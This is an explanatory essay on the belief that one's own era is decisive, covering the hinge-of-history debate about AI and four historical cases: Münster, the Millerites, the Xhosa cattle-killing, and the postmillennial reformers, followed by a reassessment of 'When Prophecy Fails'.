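# Movements that believed their era was decisive, and how their choices turned out

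## The belief that one's own time is decisive, and how to judge those who act on it

A decisive-era belief is the belief that what people do in their own time will settle the long-run future to an unusual degree. People have held such beliefs for very different reasons. Millenarian movements, which expect an imminent and total transformation of the world, usually by divine action, relied on scripture and prophecy. Some scientists who worked on the first atomic bombs relied on physics. Today some philosophers, AI researchers and philanthropists think artificial intelligence may make this century the most important in history, and some of them have changed careers or given away large sums because of it.

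The belief that one's own time is decisive puts unusual pressure on the people who hold it. If they think the next few decades will settle everything that comes after, almost any sacrifice looks small beside the stakes, whether or not they are right.

### The modern claim

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave such a period its usual name, the "hinge of history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, William MacAskill (2020) traces the idea through three of Parfit's statements. In 1984 Parfit wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In 2011 he added that we are living during the hinge, because science is giving us the power to transform ourselves and our surroundings, and because our descendants could spread through the galaxy if they survive this dangerous period. In a 2015 talk he said that this may be the critical period in the history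 of the universe if there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe. Parfit mostly asserted these claims, and his one argument, given in the 2015 talk, was that a single disaster, such as an asteroid impact, can destroy a species confined to one planet.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a much fuller case in 2021, with AI at its centre. Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series* sets it out in steps:

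- Enough technology could eventually produce a civilisation that fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years. It could be wonderful or terrible.
- That future could arrive quickly. For most of history more resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas produced more resources. The loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when extra wealth began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could do the work of scientists would close the loop again, since wealth could then buy more AI researchers, and standard growth models imply an explosion.
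- AI of that kind will more likely than not arrive this century. Here Karnofsky leaned on comparisons between the computation that AI models use and the computation that brains perform, and on a survey of AI researchers.
- The conclusion sounds wild, but the present is already strange. The world economy cannot keep growing at its current rate for another 10,000 years, because the galaxy does not hold enough atoms.
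- People alive now therefore have a chance to affect enormous numbers of people to come, and they are not ready for it.

*The Most Important Century*, the version of the series on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates two meanings of "most important". The weaker is that this century offers the last chance to shape the move from a world run by humans to a world run by something else. The stronger is that this move could fix the character of a galaxy-wide civilisation for billions of years. Only the stronger meaning depends on "lock-in", the idea that a future society could make its rulers or values permanent. Rulers have always died and new generations have replaced old ones, but minds that run as software need not age, and they could keep backup copies to reverse any change. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and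 accepted that competition between societies might keep things changing. In 2021 he put the chance that this is the most important century, in one sense or the other, at 15 to 30%.

### Doubts about the claim, and a reply

MacAskill wanted a version of the hinge claim that would help a donor decide between giving now and saving for later. The choice matters because, at a 5% real return, money left alone for 200 years becomes about 17,000 times larger. He therefore defined the influence of a time as the expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. This measures opportunity, so someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would go on to do, and who could have talked him out of politics but kept quiet, had great influence in this sense despite changing nothing. Under this definition, the hinge claim is that people alive today are among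 the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

MacAskill gave two reasons for thinking this unlikely. One is the low starting probability. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly placed person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in 100 million. To raise that to 10%, the evidence would have to be about ten million times as likely if the claim were true than if it were false. By his estimate, a clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance provides a factor of about three. When an argument leads to so improbable a conclusion, he thinks it more likely that the argument contains a mistake. As an old example of the temptation to believe one's own time is decisive, he cites Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of the Chinese state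 of Qin, who urged his master to conquer the rival states at once because "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages."

MacAskill's other reason is the growth of knowledge. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, had never heard of most threats to human survival and accepted slavery as natural. That person would have done better to pass money on to people today than to spend it trying to improve the long-run future directly. Knowledge is still growing, so people today would probably also do better to pass money on to their successors.

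In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) replied that MacAskill had addressed a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives and spreads to the stars, whereas Parfit's hinge is the period when survival is in doubt. Allowing for extinction greatly raises the low starting probability. Let *N* be the number of people living now or still to come, in millions. The chance of being among the million most influential is then the average of 1/*N* over possible futures, written E(1/*N*), which can be far larger than one divided by the average of *N*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the current generation, 7.7 billion people in Mogensen's example, is the last. That alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, some thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion. Nearly all of this comes from futures in which humanity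 ends soon, but those are the futures Parfit was worried about. The starting probability is still low, and raising it from 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 would take evidence roughly 8,500 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, which is a demanding requirement but not an absurd one.

Mogensen objected to the argument from growing knowledge on the grounds that MacAskill never distinguishes clearly between spending and investing. Recruiting more altruists counts as investing, but shaping the values of one's age, for instance through a religion, seems to count as spending. A donor also has to compare the returns to spending and investing at the same date. If both have risen together, the rise in one is no reason to wait.

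MacAskill has since moved a long way towards the view he criticised. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said he had been informally comparing predictions that extend broad historical trends with predictions based on underlying mechanisms. He judged that the second kind had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. But he did the scoring himself and covered people in his own circle, and he volunteered that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, mostly do not share his views. His other argument is better, because anyone can check it. He pointed out that AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once and so makes the next five or ten years special.

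People may not need to settle this debate before acting. Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Article*, examined six definitions of the hinge of history, proposed one of their own, and found that none fully met their three tests, which concerned human agency, relevance to decisions and implications for resources. They concluded that present dangers can justify strong action whether or not this is the most critical moment ever. If they are right, a group's ranking of its own century matters less than the danger it saw and how it chose to respond.

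### Three questions about any such group

People who look back on these groups tend to ask three questions at once: whether the belief was true, whether the action was sensible given what the group could know, and whether it turned out well. The answers often differ. A householder who insures against a fire that never happens has still acted sensibly. A drunk driver acts stupidly even if he gets home safely.

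Li Si's advice shows that the questions can be hard to answer even when the facts are plain. Qin's ruler followed it, Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC, and the dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later. Judging whether this was really the one moment in 10,000 ages would require knowing the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if Qin had waited, which no one can observe.

It is hardest to know what would have happened without a group's actions when the group set out to prevent something. Successful prevention leaves no disaster, so the warning looks mistaken. This is usually called the preparedness paradox. *Between individualism and social solidarity in vaccination policy*, a study of a 2013 polio campaign in Israel, quotes a public health physician who described doctors' years of keeping polio away as "shooting yourself in the leg", because persuading people to vaccinate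 would have been much easier after a case of the disease.

Anyone whose prophecy fails can also use the paradox as an excuse and say that the precautions worked. A quiet outcome is equally consistent with a danger averted and a danger that never existed. Telling the two apart takes further evidence, such as what happened to people who faced the same threat but did little about it.

### What a wrong belief costs

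Two more terms help in judging whether an action was sensible. A robust choice is one worth making even if the belief behind it proves false or mistimed. Karnofsky advises people who are convinced by his argument to take "robustly good actions" where they can. An irreversible choice is one that nobody can undo if the belief proves false. Such choices are central to MacAskill's recent work. *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, from Forethought, the research group where he now works, warns that fast AI progress would bring "hard-to-reverse decisions, in rapid succession".

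A small example shows why reversibility matters so much. A family believes that a flood is going to destroy its valley. Moving away costs 10 units, and if the flood comes, having moved saves the family 100, for a net gain of 90. The family can move in either of two ways. If it rents out the farm, it can return when no flood arrives and recover 8 of the 10 units, so that a false alarm costs only 2. If it sells the farm, it cannot go back, and a false alarm costs the full 10. The average result, compared with staying put, is:

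| | 5% chance of flood | 50% chance of flood |
|---|---|---|
| Renting out the farm (can be undone) | +2.6 | +44 |
| Selling the farm (cannot be undone) | −5 | +40 |

The top left figure, for instance, is 0.05 × 90 − 0.95 × 2. At 50% the family should leave, and whether it rents or sells hardly matters. At 5% it should leave only if it can come back, because renting is worthwhile at any chance above about 2%, but selling only above 10%.

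Suppose the family feels 50% sure when the evidence supports only 5%. Renting and selling would both look like excellent decisions to the family. Renting would still be a good one, by luck, but selling would be a bad one. Overconfidence does harm by leading people to make choices they can't undo, and people who believe they live in a decisive era are usually confident. Neither move is robust, because the family loses something either way if the valley stays dry. A raised granary that also kept out rats would be robust, because it would be useful even without a flood.

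The example's modest stakes favor caution. If the saving were a million units instead of 100, which is closer to how believers in a decisive era see things, selling the farm would look worthwhile even at a chance of one in a thousand, with an average gain of about 990 units. With stakes that large, the same arithmetic can be used to justify nearly any sacrifice on nearly any evidence. MacAskill lists how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous value among the problems for which nobody has a good theory. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, since a family that stays in the valley cannot undo that choice once the water arrives.

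### Why compare these groups

Four earlier groups offer a useful comparison with people who now think AI is decisive: religious movements that expected the end of the world, the atomic scientists of the 1940s, the planners of civil defence (measures such as shelters and evacuation to protect civilians in war), and the people who prepared for the Year 2000 bug, a fault in software that stored years as two digits. Each group expected a turning point or a disaster within its members' lifetimes and made real sacrifices to prepare for it. Each also left enough of a record for us to ask the three questions about it. Their evidence ranged from prophecy to computer code that anyone could inspect, so comparing them helps show how much the quality of the evidence mattered.

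The Year 2000 case fits least well, since few of the engineers involved thought they were settling the long-run future. This report includes it because the deadline was certain, the preparation was enormous, and people still disagree about whether any of it was necessary.

These four groups were hand-picked, so the fraction that turned out to be right can't serve as a base rate, which is how often something has been true in a set of comparable past cases (the reference class). Historians know most about groups that lasted or ended spectacularly. A congregation that waited for the end of the world one summer and then went back to its fields may have left no record, so judging only by the groups that lasted long enough to be studied introduces survivorship bias. There is also a bias in the other direction, because people who correctly saw a turning point coming tend to be remembered as far-sighted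 rather than classed with the prophets. Four cases can show how a belief led to a choice and how that choice helped or trapped the people who made it, but not how often this happens or how likely today's believers are to be wrong.

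## Religious movements that acted on an expected end, 1534 to 1857

Christians who expect Christ to return have long disagreed about whether he will come before or after the millennium, a thousand years of peace promised in the Book of Revelation. Their answer affects what they think they should do in the meantime. Premillennialists believe that Christ will come first and bring the millennium with him. Because they think human effort cannot produce it, they see their task as repenting, warning their neighbours and being ready. Postmillennialists believe that Christians will bring about the millennium by converting and reforming the world, and that Christ will return afterwards. The historian Randall Balmer (2021) describes American evangelicals of the early nineteenth century who thought they had to bring on the millennium "by dint of their own efforts".

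A premillennialist who thinks time is short has little reason to found a school that will take twenty years to show results, whereas a postmillennialist has good reason to found it quickly. In practice the two camps overlapped. Fletcher (2005), summarising an article by the historian James Moorhead, notes that many postmillennialists also expected violent upheaval before the better world arrived.

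The expected order of events also leaves open who should bring them about. Martin Luther and the preacher Thomas Müntzer both believed in the 1520s that the Last Days had arrived, as Norman Cohn recounts in *The Pursuit of the Millennium*. Luther concluded that armed revolt was pointless, because God was about to impose punishments far worse than death. He also thought it harmful, because it would wreck the social order in which he could spread the Gospel. Müntzer concluded that God's chosen people, the Elect, had to kill the godless to clear the way for the millennium. In July 1524 he preached this to a Saxon duke he hoped to recruit. He died within a year, after the princes crushed the peasant army he had joined. A decade later, a whole city acted on something close to Müntzer's view.

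### Münster, 1534 to 1535

Anabaptists rejected infant baptism and baptised adults who professed their faith. Governments across the Holy Roman Empire executed them for it, and most Anabaptists believed Christians should not fight back. In the early 1530s the lay preacher Melchior Hoffman carried their teaching through the Netherlands and north-west Germany. According to Anabaptist World's *What was the Anabaptist kingdom of Münster*, he also taught that Christ would return to the city of Münster at Easter 1534.

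*Münster Anabaptists* (1957), an article in the Mennonite encyclopedia GAMEO, gives dates for the Anabaptist takeover of Münster. On 5 January 1534, two envoys of Jan Matthijs arrived in the city and baptised its leading preacher, Bernhard Rothmann. Matthijs was a baker from Haarlem who became leader of the Dutch Anabaptists after the authorities in Strasbourg imprisoned Hoffman. More than a thousand people soon accepted baptism, according to *The Munster Millenarians* (Orton, 2021). Anabaptists seized the city hall on 9 February, won control of the council in that month's elections, and on 27 February expelled everyone who still refused baptism.

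No one who might have argued with Matthijs on religious grounds now had a secure place in the city. According to Christianity Today's *Reformation Apocalypticism* (1999), he confiscated the exiles' goods and had seven deacons distribute them. He and the preachers then demanded that everyone hold all property in common, following the biblical model of the first church at Jerusalem. Messengers told the persecuted Anabaptists of the Netherlands that God had chosen Münster for his kingdom, and many set out by boat. The authorities stopped most of them and put many to death.

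Münster's ruler, the prince-bishop Franz von Waldeck, had meanwhile laid siege to the city. At Easter Matthijs walked out and the besiegers killed him. The sources disagree on the date and his purpose. According to GAMEO, he left on 4 April with a few followers to scatter the army, as in the wars of ancient Israel. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Theocracy in Münster*, he left on Easter Sunday, 5 April, to meet the returning Christ.

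The end had not come on the predicted date and the prophet was dead, but his followers could hardly go home. An army was outside the walls, and anyone who had accepted adult baptism was liable to execution beyond them. Another Dutchman, Jan van Leiden, took over. He introduced polygamy against the judgement of Rothmann and other preachers, put down a revolt, and became "king of the New Zion" after the defenders beat off a major assault on 31 August. *Sometimes It's the Place* (Suderman, 2017) lists lying, cursing one's parents and disobeying one's husband among the capital crimes under his rule. Van Leiden later confessed to killing forty-eight people himself.

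Much of this comes from his enemies. The confession came from a prisoner whom the bishop's men tortured. The only surviving account by someone who lived under the Anabaptists in Münster is by Heinrich Gresbeck, who betrayed the city to the bishop. Suderman thinks historians have been too quick to dismiss the episode as fanaticism, and reads it as a kind of political theatre that showed the violence of ordinary sixteenth-century government. The Münsterites said they did nothing their neighbours were not doing. This is a fair answer to the charge that they were unusually cruel, but it does not make their plan any better. Suderman does not dispute the executions, and says they kept everyone left in the city afraid.

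As food ran short, the defenders sent the old and the sick outside the walls. On 25 June 1535 Gresbeck led the bishop's soldiers through a gate, and they killed most of the men. In January 1536 the victors executed van Leiden and two associates, then hung their bodies in cages from a church tower, where the cages remain.

The damage spread well beyond the city. Catholics used Münster as an argument against all Protestants, and Protestants used it against all Anabaptists, including the majority who had never taken up arms. It is less clear whether the Anabaptist takeover also kept Münster from staying Protestant. The nineteenth-century historian Ludwig Keller thought the city would have stayed Protestant, like some of its neighbours, if the Anabaptists had never taken it. This is doubtful, according to GAMEO, because the Catholic Church was recovering ground wherever it could. Small Anabaptist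 congregations survived in the region, and in 1612 a later bishop was still trying to convert Anabaptists whose neighbours considered them pious and hard-working.

### The Millerites, 1843 to 1844

William Miller, a farmer on the New York-Vermont border, calculated when the world would end. He had no visions and distrusted people who did. In 1818, after years of studying the Bible, he concluded that in about twenty-five years "our present state would be wound up" (quoted in *Apocalyptic Anxiety*). He wrote out his reasoning four years later but at first refused to publish it.

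Miller began from a verse in the Book of Daniel which says that 2,300 days will pass before the sanctuary is cleansed. He took the cleansing to be the purification of the earth at Christ's return. He counted each day as a year, relying on passages such as Numbers 14:34, where God sets a year of punishment for each day. He started the count in 457 BC, when a Persian king issued a decree in favour of restoring Jerusalem. Since 2,300 − 457 = 1,843, he expected the end in about 1843. The calculation was off by a year because the calendar has no year zero, so 2,300 full years from 457 BC end in 1844.

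Anyone with a Bible and a pencil could check the sum, and I suspect this was much of its appeal. But checking it didn't test the assumptions behind it, which were that days meant years, that the sanctuary was the earth and that the count began in 457 BC. No evidence available in 1840 could have shown any of these to be wrong before the date arrived.

Miller's message spread because he found a good publicist, the Boston minister Joshua Himes. By the early 1840s, an active press had carried it across New England, the mid-Atlantic states and the West (Heath 2012). Miller had preferred to say "about 1843", but under pressure for a more exact date he named the year from March 1843 to March 1844. When that year passed without the expected end, his followers turned to other calendars. In the summer of 1844 one of them, Samuel Snow, argued for 22 October, the Day of Atonement as reckoned by the Karaites,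 a Jewish sect. According to h2g2's *The Great Disappointment of 1844*, this was by then the last date possible under the calculation. Miller accepted it only about two weeks beforehand.

Estimates of the following vary widely. According to American Heritage's *When the Hereafter Was Now*, hundreds of thousands of Americans waited through that October night. Miller himself guessed that there were about fifty thousand believers, and he had no obvious motive to understate the number. The larger figure presumably includes people who were curious or nervous but not committed. Black Americans were among the believers, but as Baker (2023) points out in *The Year of Jubilee is Come*, historians almost completely ignored them until recently.

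Some Millerite farmers left their crops in the field that autumn, and some shopkeepers closed or gave away their stock. Many more believers lost their churches. Taylor's *Origins of Millerite Separatism* describes how believers came to regard anyone who opposed Miller's teaching as sinful, including their own ministers and congregations. The quarrel peaked in the summer of 1843, when a sermon by the evangelist Charles Fitch deepened the division.

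The best-known stories about the Millerites are less reliable. Patheos' *The Great Disappointment of William Miller* repeats the usual version, in which many believers gave away everything they owned, put on white robes and waited on hilltops or in trees. Historians generally treat the robes as a legend, and Himes was still denouncing the story in a letter to a magazine fifty years later. The Millerites' contemporaries saw them as fanatics and dupes, and Land (1994) argues in *The Historians and the Millerites* that this image shaped almost everything later writers said about them.

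Doctors also blamed Miller for driving people mad. The head of the state asylum at Worcester, Massachusetts, attributed nearly 7% of a year's admissions to the movement, and more than half of those with religious causes (Numbers and Numbers 1993, *Millerism and Madness*, in Ronald Numbers and Jonathan Butler's collection *The Disappointed*). These figures are hard to interpret because newspapers widely discussed the end of the world in 1843, and someone who was already ill might well have talked about it. A rise in the total number of religious cases would be better evidence than Miller's share of them.

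On 23 October most Millerites still had their farms, families and neighbours, though the neighbours laughed at them. A minority went on to found the Adventist churches, but the rest could return to ordinary life, unlike the people of Münster. The movement left fields unharvested, and it also drew effort away from social reform. Himes had been an active abolitionist, and his Boston chapel had been a meeting place for reformers, before he put his considerable energy into publicising the predicted date.

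### The Xhosa cattle-killing, 1856 to 1857

In April 1856 a girl of about sixteen named Nongqawuse, who lived near the Gxarha river in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa, began to report messages from the dead. She said two strangers had come to her while she was guarding the fields against birds, and gave the names of men long dead. They told her that the whole Xhosa nation would rise from the dead if the people killed all their cattle, which witchcraft had defiled. The people were also to stop sowing, dig new grain pits, and build new houses and cattle-folds. Her uncle Mhlakaza passed the messages on, and the Xhosa king, Sarhili, put his authority behind them.

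The Xhosa were already desperate, as J. B. Peires shows in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (1986). They had been resisting the Cape Colony for nearly eighty years. In the war of 1850 to 1853, British troops burned their crops and took every cow they could find. Sir George Grey, who became governor in late 1854, set British magistrates over the chiefs in the half of the country that Britain had annexed. A cattle disease called lungsickness had also arrived in 1853 with a shipload of European bulls, and one chief lost 2,400 of his 2,500 animals.

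The Xhosa first took sensible precautions against the disease, fencing off their herds, burning the surrounding pasture and keeping strange cattle out. Sarhili had more than twenty people killed for witchcraft or for breaking quarantine. None of this stopped the disease, because an infected animal could look healthy for months.

Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, argues that owners overcame their reluctance to kill their cattle because they were nearly certain that lungsickness would kill the animals anyway. If nine in ten were going to die, an owner who slaughtered ten for meat and hides lost only one that would have lived. In the early months Sarhili seems to have killed only in herds where the disease had appeared, and he kept his corn. But the prophecy also required killing healthy cattle, which he could have used to rebuild a herd, and giving up the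 corn and the next year's crop, which lungsickness could not affect.

The dead did not rise in mid-August 1856, the first date that Nongqawuse gave. Sarhili explained that people had been selling their cattle instead of sacrificing them. Many believers had at least earned some money from these sales. Now they stopped selling, which made the killing much harder to recover from. Further dates passed in November, January and February. Believers increasingly blamed the minority who had refused to kill, because they believed the new cattle could not appear until all the old ones were dead. This belief made the prophecy almost impossible to disprove while any refuser still owned a cow. It also gave believers a reason to attack their neighbours' herds and gardens, and the country came close to civil war. The movement finally collapsed after another failure in May 1857.

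The usual estimates are that the Xhosa killed 400,000 cattle, that 40,000 people starved, and that at least another 40,000 left home to look for food. These figures are rough. Peires cites a colonial official's letter of January 1857 for the cattle, and a newspaper and a bishop for the deaths, and says the totals agree with his own estimates. The Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) gives 300,000 to 400,000 cattle.

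Peires also writes that about 85% of all Xhosa men took part, which is probably too high. The figure comes from his earlier article, where it covers only the seven worst-affected chiefdoms in the annexed territory. He estimated it from the fall in the male population during 1857, assuming that most of the men who had gone were believers.

*Jeff Peires Reprises 'The Dead Will Arise' for History in Public Life* (Kros, 2022) summarizes Peires's argument that Grey used the famine to speed up the conquest. The colony gave most of the remaining Xhosa land to white settlers and to its black allies, and tens of thousands of hungry people went to work for wages in the colony.

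#### Why it happened

Grey said that the chiefs had planned the cattle-killing to start a war. Many Xhosa have believed ever since that Grey planned it to destroy them. Peires calls both explanations as fantastic as the movement itself, although he thinks the second contains a larger truth about who had made the Xhosa desperate. According to a popular account in the Daily Maverick (2025), the Xhosa culled cattle to slow the disease. That may be why some owners killed cattle early on, but it doesn't explain why the Xhosa also destroyed their corn.

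Peires claims that lungsickness was a necessary but not sufficient cause of the cattle-killing. His best evidence comes from two chiefdoms. Chief Anta's herds in the far north never caught the disease, and his was the only chiefdom that entirely refused to take part. Chief Feni resisted the prophecy for almost a year, but began killing his cattle in April 1857 when they fell ill, even though the prophecy had already failed repeatedly.

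Joshua Slingers (2022), in *Nongqawuse's Prophecies Revisited*, thinks Peires's emphasis on the cattle disease gives too little weight to religion. He points to chiefs who lost most of their cattle and still refused to kill the rest. He also cites Christian Andreas, who found that the colonial figures for cattle deaths were unreliable and that losses were very uneven. Andreas also noted that the disease had arrived more than a year before the killing began. The chiefs' refusal doesn't refute Peires, who said himself that the disease was not enough to explain the killing. Andreas's findings are a bigger problem for him, because a disease that had been present for over a year doesn't by itself explain why people acted when they did. Slingers adds an explanation from Xhosa religion, in which the dead remained close to the living and sacrifice was the normal way to put things right with them.

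Other historians disagree about who led the movement. Helen Bradford objects that male writers have made Nongqawuse the puppet of her uncle, Mhlakaza, even though she was the only person who could hear the spirits. Jack Lewis's account centres on tensions between Xhosa social classes. Peires identified Mhlakaza as Wilhelm Goliat, a former Christian convert, which would explain how the idea of a general resurrection reached the prophecy, but *Raising the dead* (Davies, 2007) disputes the identification.

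These arguments matter because colonial writers used the episode for decades as proof that Africans were irrational. Peires's findings about the two parties suggest that the generous and public-spirited people were under the most pressure to kill their cattle, which proved ruinous. The believers called themselves *amathamba*, "the soft ones", meaning people willing to put a common duty before themselves. They called the refusers *amagogotya*, the hard or stingy ones, and some of the refusers were in fact rich men who had begun selling food that custom expected them to share. The believers thought that anyone who kept their cattle was holding back the resurrection of everybody's parents and children.

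### Reformers who thought the millennium was up to them

In March 1835 Charles Finney, the most famous revival preacher in the United States, told a New York audience that the millennium "may come in this country in three years" if the church did all its duty. Bratt (2009), in *The Reorientation of American Protestantism, 1835–1845*, notes that historians often use the line as a motto for the period. Finney's forecast was about as urgent as Miller's and no better supported, but it was conditional on the church doing a great deal of work.

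Finney held that a revival came from "the right use of appropriate means" and not from a miracle, as Christian History Institute's *American Postmillennialism* explains. He was willing to try new methods, such as calling anxious sinners to a bench at the front. His meetings at Rochester, New York, in 1830 and 1831 filled the churches and put taverns out of business, according to Christianity Today's *Charles Grandison Finney*.

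Finney's converts and allies campaigned for temperance, the abolition of slavery, peace, women's rights and education. Christian History Institute's *The Blessing of Abraham* describes how Oberlin College in Ohio, where he taught, became a centre for several of these causes, including public schooling for the children of free black people as well as white children.

The reformers opposed slavery partly because they thought it had no place in a millennial society. But helping people escape slavery and teaching children to read did lasting good whether or not the millennium arrived within the three years, and many people who cared nothing for the millennium made the same choices. It is therefore hard to know how much credit the belief deserves. Quakers had campaigned against slavery for generations without a deadline, and enslaved people did not need a deadline to oppose it.

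The reformers' record also has bad parts. Finney refused communion to slaveholders but seated black and white worshippers separately at his New York church. In 1836 he urged the abolitionist Theodore Weld to make abolition secondary to revival, because he feared that agitation would bring civil war. Lyman Beecher, another leading revivalist, hoped the millennium would begin in America and warned of a Catholic plot to take over the West. In August 1834, shortly after Beecher preached against Catholicism in Boston, a mob burned down a nearby convent.

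The temperance movement also changed as it grew. Its campaigners began by persuading people to drink less, then demanded that governments forbid alcohol. Their successors won national Prohibition in the United States in 1920. Prohibition was a mistake that caused a lot of trouble, but a later vote could correct it, and the country repealed it after thirteen years.

The largest question about the reformers is whether they helped cause the Civil War, which killed more than 600,000 soldiers. In the familiar view that Bratt describes, they filled American culture with moral demands that helped make a war over slavery inevitable. If so, their urgency contributed to those deaths and also helped free about four million people. There is no way to know whether less fervent opponents of slavery would have found a more peaceful route or left those people enslaved for another generation.

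### What separated the ruinous cases

The four movements differ in several ways that could explain why two of them ended in mass death.

| | Gave up their means of living | Obeyed a prophet | Used force | Set a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Münster | Pooled their property, then starved under siege | Yes, on pain of death | Yes | Easter 1534 |
| Xhosa believers | Cattle, corn and a sowing season | Most did, under pressure from chiefs and kin | Against those who refused | Several, August 1856 to May 1857 |
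| Millerites | Some lost a harvest or a shop's stock | No, Miller published his reasoning | No | Finally 22 October 1844 |
| Postmillennial reformers | No | No | Mostly persuasion, later laws | A hope of three years, with conditions |

Setting a date seems to have done the least harm by itself, though it looks like the most foolish of these choices. The Millerites fixed a day as firmly as anyone, and when it passed they learned they were wrong. A date is dangerous when people have to do something beforehand that they can't undo. The Xhosa had to empty their grain pits before the new grain came. After that, each failure left them with less to go back to and more reason to hope that the next date would be right.

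Deferring to a prophet was harmful because it removed the people who could have stopped the movement. Peires records that some Xhosa men who travelled to the Gxarha to see for themselves came home firm unbelievers. Most people never went, and relied on rumour and their king. In Münster the doubters were in exile, dead or keeping quiet. Miller's followers, by contrast, could read his critics in the newspaper, and he had no power to punish anyone who agreed with them.

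Movements that used force found it far harder to stop. After Münster expelled its Catholics and Lutherans and fought off the bishop's army, surrender would probably mean death, so even residents who had lost all faith in Jan van Leiden had some reason to keep guarding the walls.

Comparing these movements has limited value because their neighbours treated them very differently. An army besieged Münster, and the governor of the neighbouring colony wanted the Xhosa's land. The Millerites lived in peace, and their neighbours usually did nothing worse than mock them. Perhaps a Millerite movement under siege would also have ended in a massacre.

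The Xhosa case allows a closer comparison, because people in the same region faced the same cattle disease, lungsickness, and the same governor, but chose differently. Chief Kama's district and the Mfengu, African allies of the colony, lost cattle as heavily as the believers did, and most of the Mfengu refused to kill the rest. Chief Toyise and most of his people also refused, though lungsickness had left them with comparatively few cattle. The comparison isn't perfect, since Kama, Toyise and the Mfengu had all gained land from the frontier wars and had the colony's favour. But some of the refusers had fought the colony. One of them, Mjuza, had led an attack on a mission station in 1851, and British troops later shot and wounded him. He was ready to believe Nongqawuse, but after visiting her he decided she was a fake and became one of her most determined opponents. By the end of 1857, the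 chiefdoms outside the core of the movement were taking in refugees from the districts that had believed.

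## What believers do when the predicted date passes

Most Millerites went back to ordinary life after October 1844, while many Xhosa believers responded to each failed date by killing more cattle. The best-known theory about how people react to a failed prediction comes from a study of a small group near Chicago that expected a catastrophic flood in 1954. In *When Prophecy Fails*, the psychologists Festinger, Riecken and Schachter (1956) reported that the failure made the group surer of its beliefs and keener to spread them. The book shaped research on religion for decades, but recent archival work has shown that much of its account is wrong.

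### The flood of December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 they told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would collect her followers the day before. Her most important supporters were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian, who ran a discussion group on saucers and the occult in East Lansing.

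The psychologists wanted to test Leon Festinger's idea of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when something they believe conflicts with something else they know. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy can't easily give up the belief, and he can't deny that the day has passed. But he can find an excuse for the failure and try to convince other people, since each new convert makes the belief look more reasonable. So Festinger and his colleagues predicted that believers would recruit more after a failed prediction if five conditions held: they were deeply convinced, they had acted in ways that were hard to undo, the prediction was specific, its failure was undeniable, and they had fellow believers to support them.

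The three men and several paid observers joined the group by posing as believers. Discover puts the group at perhaps ten core members and twenty looser sympathisers, with at least four investigators among them. On the night of 20 December Martin repeatedly sent everyone out to her back yard to meet saucers that never came. Early the next morning she wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been refusing most interviews now contacted the newspapers themselves. The psychologists took this as proof of their theory, which they thought could also explain the Millerites and perhaps the first Christians.

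### What the researchers left out

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), the political scientist Thomas Kelly compared the book with the researchers' notes, many from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers. The article appeared online in November 2025 and in the journal's 2026 volume.

Festinger and his colleagues wrote that the group did little to recruit before the flood date, apart from a brief burst of publicity in late summer. Kelly found that the group had been trying to recruit for months. In April 1954 Martin was already receiving messages to gather friends and spread the news. In August Charles Laughead sent her prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book, apparently none of them printed it, but a magazine called *Roundhouse* printed it in September and published a sequel in October. Martin also quarrelled with the local police over her efforts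 to convert high-school students.

Kelly gives the example of two strangers' visits to Martin's house. Early in December, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man selling cemetery plots, and the psychologists treated this as part of a pattern of minimal recruiting. On 18 December she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, and they used this to illustrate how hard the group was now working to win converts.

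Some of his other evidence is weaker. Several of the liveliest scenes in the notes date from 18 and 19 December, after the saucers had already failed to arrive once and the newspapers had made the group famous. Festinger could have said that these scenes fitted his theory, though he could hardly have said so about the messages of April.

After the flood did not come, the group's enthusiasm soon faded. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no leadership or recruiting. The group broke up. In 1955 Martin told a saucer magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". She spent the rest of her life channelling messages under the name Sister Thedra. Her later followers compiled twenty-four volumes of her teachings, which contain no defence of the 1954 prophecy or the message that explained its failure.

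Kelly's claim that Martin recanted is a little too strong. Martin seems to have changed her account of what she had expected, and in the same magazine article Charles Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly concedes that he found no formal recantation by either of the Laugheads, and all three went on studying alien messages together. The group's collapse is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how long it would have lasted if the authorities had left it alone. Martin left the Chicago area under threat of commitment to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting to keep custody of their children after Charles's sister questioned his sanity.

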